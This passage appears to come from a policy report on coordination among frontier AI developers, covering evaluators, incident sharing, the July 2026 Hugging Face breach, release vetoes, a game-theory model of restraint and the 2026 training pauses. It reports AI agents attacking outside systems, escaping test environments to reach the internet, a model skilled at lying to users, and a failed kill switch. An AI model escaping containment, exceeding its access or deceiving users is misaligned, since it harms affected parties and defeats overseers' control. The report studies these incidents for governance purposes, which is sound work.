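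Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, Formosa Deportiva reports. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear could deprive evaluators of information that no access agreement would replace.

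One advantage of embedded evaluators over cross-testing between rivals is that a non-profit that sells no models can see unreleased work without using it to build a competing product. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might notice a fault that both companies share. Its contracts should let it warn one company about a safety problem it finds at the other, without revealing commercial details.

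### Sharing warnings about copying

The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported on 6 April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, which is distillation that breaches a model's terms of service. This is the best-known use of the channel, and it protects the members' business as well as the public.

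People familiar with the arrangement described it to Bloomberg, but the companies have not published a list of what they exchange. Signs of a copying campaign would presumably be useful to share, such as groups of accounts that send similar questions in bulk. A copier blocked by OpenAI may move to Claude or Gemini, so a warning lets the next company look for the same pattern.

The scheme's effect is unknown. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how many warnings led to a blocked account, how long each company took to act, and how many ordinary customers it blocked by mistake. It is also unclear whether the scheme has made copying harder or only moved it to better-hidden accounts.

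The companies probably found this easier than sharing safety incidents because the threat comes from outside. None has to admit a mistake, and all lose if a copier sells a cheaper model. But the suspected copiers are competitors too, so under competition law each company should decide alone whether to cut off a customer.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach shows how much time better reporting could have saved. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. SBS counts four days, including the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

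| Date | Event | What rivals could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a security test | Nothing, without a warning |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Check whether their own agents had reached outside systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them | Start checking at once, if OpenAI had told them privately |
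| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Review their own tests |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviews its tests and finds three incidents of its own | Check the same contractor's tests, if Anthropic had warned them |
| 29 July | The contractor, Irregular, tells OpenAI about the fault | Stop the affected tests, once Irregular had told them too |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their findings | Compare the causes with their own incidents |

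OpenAI was best placed to act sooner because it held the records of its agents' activity, yet it took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to discover that its own agents were the likely attackers. It told the public within about a day of that discovery, so a private call to its rivals on 20 July would have gained them very little, and faster detection would have helped much more.

Anthropic could perhaps have started its review a week earlier, on 16 July, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face's first notice contained enough to make another AI developer suspect its own agents. After 21 July, every company running similar tests, including Google and Meta, had a clear reason to check. Neither Google nor Meta has said publicly when it began checking.

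Anthropic knew about the fault in Irregular's tests by 24 July, but OpenAI did not hear of it for another five days. A sharing agreement would have saved more time here than at any other stage. Anthropic may not have known which competitors used the same contractor. If the Forum or the planned standards body held a confidential list of each company's testing contractors, a company could warn everyone affected within hours.

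These well-known cases may be a small part of the total. California's lawsuit against OpenAI describes the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has tested that allegation yet, but a rival running similar agents would want to know about the other 79.

### Subpoenas and candour

In October the Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an Axios source who said the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC wants documents on incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material and content about privacy policies. The same source said the agency also plans to question senior executives and to send demands to other AI companies later.

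This could discourage candour. An engineer's note about a weak safeguard becomes evidence if the company was advertising the product as safe at the time. Staff may write less down, or managers may have lawyers run the investigation so that its records are privileged. At Anthropic, privileged documents are among the few things METR cannot see, so records shielded from regulators this way could also be hidden from evaluators. A company that tests a rival's model might worry that the FTC will demand its findings too.

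Subpoenas also make it harder to hide an incident. Suppose disclosing one would cost a company $20 million in legal fees and lost sales, and being caught hiding it would cost $100 million. On money alone, the company should disclose if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 20%. If investigators treat every disclosure as the start of a case, the cost of disclosing might rise to $50 million and the threshold to 50%. But if their demands for documents also raise the chance of being caught from 30% to 70%, the company still does better to disclose.

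There is no good evidence yet of which effect is stronger. OpenAI signed up its four assessors after the subpoenas, so the subpoenas did not stop formal cooperation, but that is little evidence of what engineers now write in their notes.

The usual reply is that a legal duty to report would stop companies from choosing whether to disclose incidents. The companies partly agree. Altman has backed a formal process for disclosing significant incidents to the government, according to Mint, and Rai reports that OpenAI wants common systems for classifying and tracking them. The law already sets deadlines for reporting some serious incidents.

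A duty to report incidents affects a company's decision only if the penalty is large enough. In the example, California's maximum fine of $1 million would lower the threshold only from 50% to 49.5%. Near misses, such as an agent that reached the internet and did nothing there, are often the most useful warnings for a rival. Legal definitions leave them out, so a company can comply with the law without reporting them.

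American airlines must report accidents, but pilots can report smaller errors confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. AI developers could have a similar arrangement, with compulsory reports and substantial fines for serious incidents, and a protected channel for near misses. The protection should cover only the report itself. If it also covered the underlying logs, a company could keep evidence from the FTC by reporting it first.

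## Deciding when to release, pause or leave

Test results and incident reports protect people only if someone has the power to act on them. When a company builds a model alone, its own managers have that power. Partners in a joint model have to agree in advance who can release it, who can stop it and how a partner can leave, because close to a launch each will have money at stake as well as a view on safety.

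### Who can release a joint model

Suppose three partners have finished a model and must decide whether to release it. They could have agreed on any of these rules:

| Rule | Who can block release | Who can force release | Once every partner holds a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any partner, for any reason | Nobody | One partner can release in breach of contract, and the others can only sue |
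| Majority | Any two partners | Any two partners | The outvoted partner can still release its own copy |
| Safety veto | Any partner that presents evidence of a danger | A majority, if nobody objects or a reviewer rejects the objection | The veto restrains only partners that respect it |
| Outside panel | The panel | Nobody, if the panel can only approve or refuse | The panel can withdraw approval but cannot retrieve a copy |

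If a partner publishes the weights, none of these rules can undo it.

Suppose that each of three partners has a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one and a 20% chance of objecting to a safe one, and that they judge independently. If release requires unanimity, a dangerous model gets out only when all three make the mistake, which has a probability of 0.1%, but at least one partner blocks a safe model 49% of the time. Under majority voting, a dangerous model gets out 2.8% of the time and a safe one is blocked about 10% of the time. If every partner has a copy of the weights and releases the model whenever it thinks the model is safe, one mistake is enough, and a dangerous model gets out 27% of the time. Partners who read the same test reports will often make the same mistakes, so the real differences are smaller. Even so, who holds the weights probably matters more than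 the voting rule.

A unanimity rule lets any partner block the release of a dangerous model, but if the rule also applies to pauses, any partner can keep such a model running. Release should therefore need broad agreement, any one partner should be able to pause a model, and restarting it should count as a new release.

A partner can also misuse a safety veto. Suppose the joint model would earn one partner $15 million a month but reduce sales of its own model by $40 million a month. That partner would gain $25 million for each month it delayed the launch, even if it thought the joint model was safe. A partner that uses its veto should have to state its evidence, and the veto should last only until an outside panel rules, perhaps within 30 days. Every partner must be able to call on the panel. Under Microsoft and OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the panel apparently could act only after OpenAI had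 declared AGI. A veto with a quick outside review is probably the best of these arrangements, because it lets one worried partner stop a launch but prevents a partner from prolonging the delay for commercial reasons.

### Why restraint is hard to keep up

Rivals that build separate models have no joint vote, so each must decide whether to hold back in the hope that the others will too. A repeated game shows when holding back is rational. In each period, two companies choose whether to hold back or race. Each earns 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A company that races while the other holds back earns 5. Each warns that if the other races, it will race in every later period.

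Let *δ* (delta) be the weight a company gives to the next period's earnings compared with this period's. It is low if the company is impatient or thinks the race will soon be over. If the rival notices a breach after one period, the company that breached earns 5 instead of 3 in that period, then 1 instead of 3 in every later period. It gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later period, so restraint holds if the later periods together count for at least as much as the present one. Their combined weight is *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …, which equals *δ*/(1 − *δ*) and is at least 1 when *δ* is at least 0.5. The same threshold can be calculated directly as (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

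If the rival takes *k* periods to notice, the company earns the extra 2 in each of them. Restraint then holds only if the periods after discovery make up at least half of the total weight. Their share is *δ*ᵏ, so the condition becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ 0.5.

| Periods before the rival notices | Lowest *δ* at which restraint holds | How long the company must expect the race to last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 periods |
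| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 periods |
| 4 | 0.84 | 6.3 periods |
| 12 | 0.94 | 17.8 periods |

The last column treats *δ* purely as the chance that the race continues for another period. If a period is a month and a company could hide a breach for four months, it will hold back only if it expects the race to last at least six months. Embedded evaluators help because they can shorten the time before rivals find out about a breach.

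The game leaves out the possibility of a decisive lead. Suppose a breach has a chance *q* of winning the race and earning the company 5 in every later period. If breaches are noticed after one period, a company will then keep to the agreement only if *δ*(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5. At *q* = 0.4, *δ* must be at least 0.83. At *q* = 0.5 or more, a company that discounts the future at all will breach, because its rival may never be able to retaliate.

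It also leaves out companies that never agreed to hold back. If competition from outsiders cuts the reward for mutual restraint from 3 to 2 and changes nothing else, the required *δ* rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Finally, the players always agree on what a breach is, whereas real companies can honestly disagree about whether a new model is a breach or an ordinary update. If each period carries a 10% chance that one of them mistakes an innocent release for a breach and starts racing, restraint is more likely than not to collapse within seven periods. Companies would do better to investigate first and retaliate in proportion, but that gives a real cheat more time.

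### Two promises to stop

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

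OpenAI alone would judge a rival's values, caution and chances of success, and few companies are likely to conclude that a competitor is both ahead of them and more careful. OpenAI appears never to have used the clause. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody held the ring. This makes some sense, because helping the leading project finish would concentrate power in it. A rival that accepted OpenAI's help on condition that OpenAI stop competing would also have invited an antitrust case.

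Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set safeguards for each level of capability its models might reach. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does, which makes preventing it a collective action problem. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

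The new policy keeps a narrower duty to delay. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post imagining a future crisis at the company, quotes an appendix that requires Anthropic to delay "as needed" while it has a lead. The duty ends when Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or when it has used up the lead. If Anthropic were two months ahead and found a fault that took five months to repair, the duty would cover only the first two months.

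This is more credible than the old promise because the company gives up less by keeping it. But it applies only when the company is ahead, which is when the pressure to race is weakest. In a close race, each company could decide that it had no lead to give up, and then none would have to pause. Like the repeated game, the new policy makes restraint depend on competitors, but there is no agreement on how they should respond.

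### The September essay and the replies

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for such an agreement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had set. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

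He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what the others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hindered such agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it. Training would continue, but developers would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

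Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that by 2026 an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman had already told OpenAI staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, Siddiqui (2026) reported the day before the essay in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. With the endorsements from Altman, Musk and Hassabis, all four companies had backed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Hassabis had given up running Google's AI work in August, as The National reports, so his support may have had less effect on Google's plans than the others' support had on their own companies.

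Zuckerberg argued that AI companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate. Huang dismissed warnings of existential risk as unscientific and opposed new regulation. A slowdown by the four endorsers would therefore have left out Meta, as well as Chinese developers, who took no part in the exchange.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists other pressures against an agreement, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, though OpenAI postponed its offering for the rest of the year while it worked on safety.

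### The pauses of 2026

In the pauses that followed, as in those before the essay, each company decided alone when to stop and when to resume. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. On 28 September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Fladgate reports that the model was good at lying to users in tests, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

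The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found ways to escape, move between machines and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training on 1 October. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so a rival that had paused in return could have waited three weeks without knowing that OpenAI was training again. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a separate review and had not verified the repairs.

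Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, putting off pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller research projects are continuing and will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic may extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January.

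Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one group of models and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. It also notes that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, in share-offering documents where a false statement carries legal risk. This disclosure is the best public evidence that the delay is real, though it doesn't show how much the delay cost.

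Anthropic released a model soon after the September essay and two more in November. It also declined to let Britain's AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, its first such refusal for a major model, according to Fladgate. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for outside checks. Google and SpaceX do not appear to have announced any pause in training since their leaders endorsed the essay.

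Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. If a new model arrived every 90 days, researchers could still use the newest one for capability research on 76 of those days. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If models arrived at the same rate, a 90-day wait would slow capability research much more, because researchers would always be using the previous model.

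OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI thinks it would be best to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, together with other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its model.

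Anthropic's time limit would be easier to check, since checking it requires only two dates and an agreed definition of a frontier model. OpenAI's limits are more closely related to the danger, but perplexity is an imperfect measure of it, because tools and post-training can make a model more dangerous without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Both companies want common rules so that careful developers do not fall behind careless ones.

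No coordinated pause has taken place. Companies that tried one without legal backing would add to their antitrust risk, and subscribers are already suing over the September endorsements. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments could start with domestic rules before an international agreement. Such rules would define a breach for American companies and let officials punish it without waiting for rivals to retaliate, but they would not bind Chinese developers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the United States has a larger lead over those developers than Amodei assumes, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, but his belief that companies can build AI safely would still count against it.

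### Leaving a partnership

The right to leave gives a partner some influence over the others, but only if leaving is a realistic option for that partner. A partnership agreement should cover five matters.

A partner that supplies computing power or runs the safeguards should give the others enough notice to replace it before leaving, perhaps six months. One that only contributes data could leave sooner. A partner that thinks the model is dangerous should be able to stop its own work on new capabilities at once, but it should keep any safeguards it runs going during the notice period.

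The price for buying out a partner should be based on what an equally good model would cost to build when the partner leaves, rather than on what the partner put in, because AI models lose value quickly. Suppose a partner paid 40% of a $1 billion project, and a year later an equally good model would cost $600 million to build. The partner's share would then be worth $240 million. If leaving over a safety dispute meant losing the whole amount, the partner would probably stay and keep quiet, so the agreement should set the same price whatever the reason for leaving.

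The agreement should say whether a departing partner may keep a copy of the shared model's weights, and which version. The version saved on the day the partner gave notice is a fair choice, because the partner helped to make it but has no claim to later training. If the partner may not keep a copy, it should delete the weights and let an outsider inspect its systems to confirm this. The same terms should apply to smaller models distilled from the shared one.

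**Continuing safety duties.** Everyone with a copy of the model should protect it, keep the logs, and warn the other holders about jailbreaks and faults for as long as any version is in use, even after the partnership ends. If a former partner finds a dangerous fault two years later, the other copies will probably have it too.

The partners should name one company to maintain the model after they separate, and set aside the money before release. If monitoring and repairs cost $2 million a month, two years would cost $48 million. When the money runs out, the maintainer should take hosted versions offline unless someone else takes over. If the weights are public, the maintainer can publish repairs and warnings but cannot make anyone use them. This is a reason to settle maintenance before voting on whether to publish the weights.

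### Early signs of failure

Any of the signs below may have an innocent explanation, but partners who notice two at once should hold a joint review before the next large training run.

- The partners shorten a safety test to keep a launch date.
- Someone proposes to relax a capability threshold just as a model approaches it.
- A partner learns about an incident from the press, or weeks after the others knew.
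- The same partner raises safety objections whenever its own product is about to launch, and at no other time.
- A partner sends less experienced staff, delivers data late or proposes building two versions, as Airbus did before the joint fighter collapsed.
- Outside evaluators get less access than the contract promised, or employees stop talking to them.
- A pause ends without anyone having run the tests that were supposed to end it.
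- The emergency stop does not work. Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.
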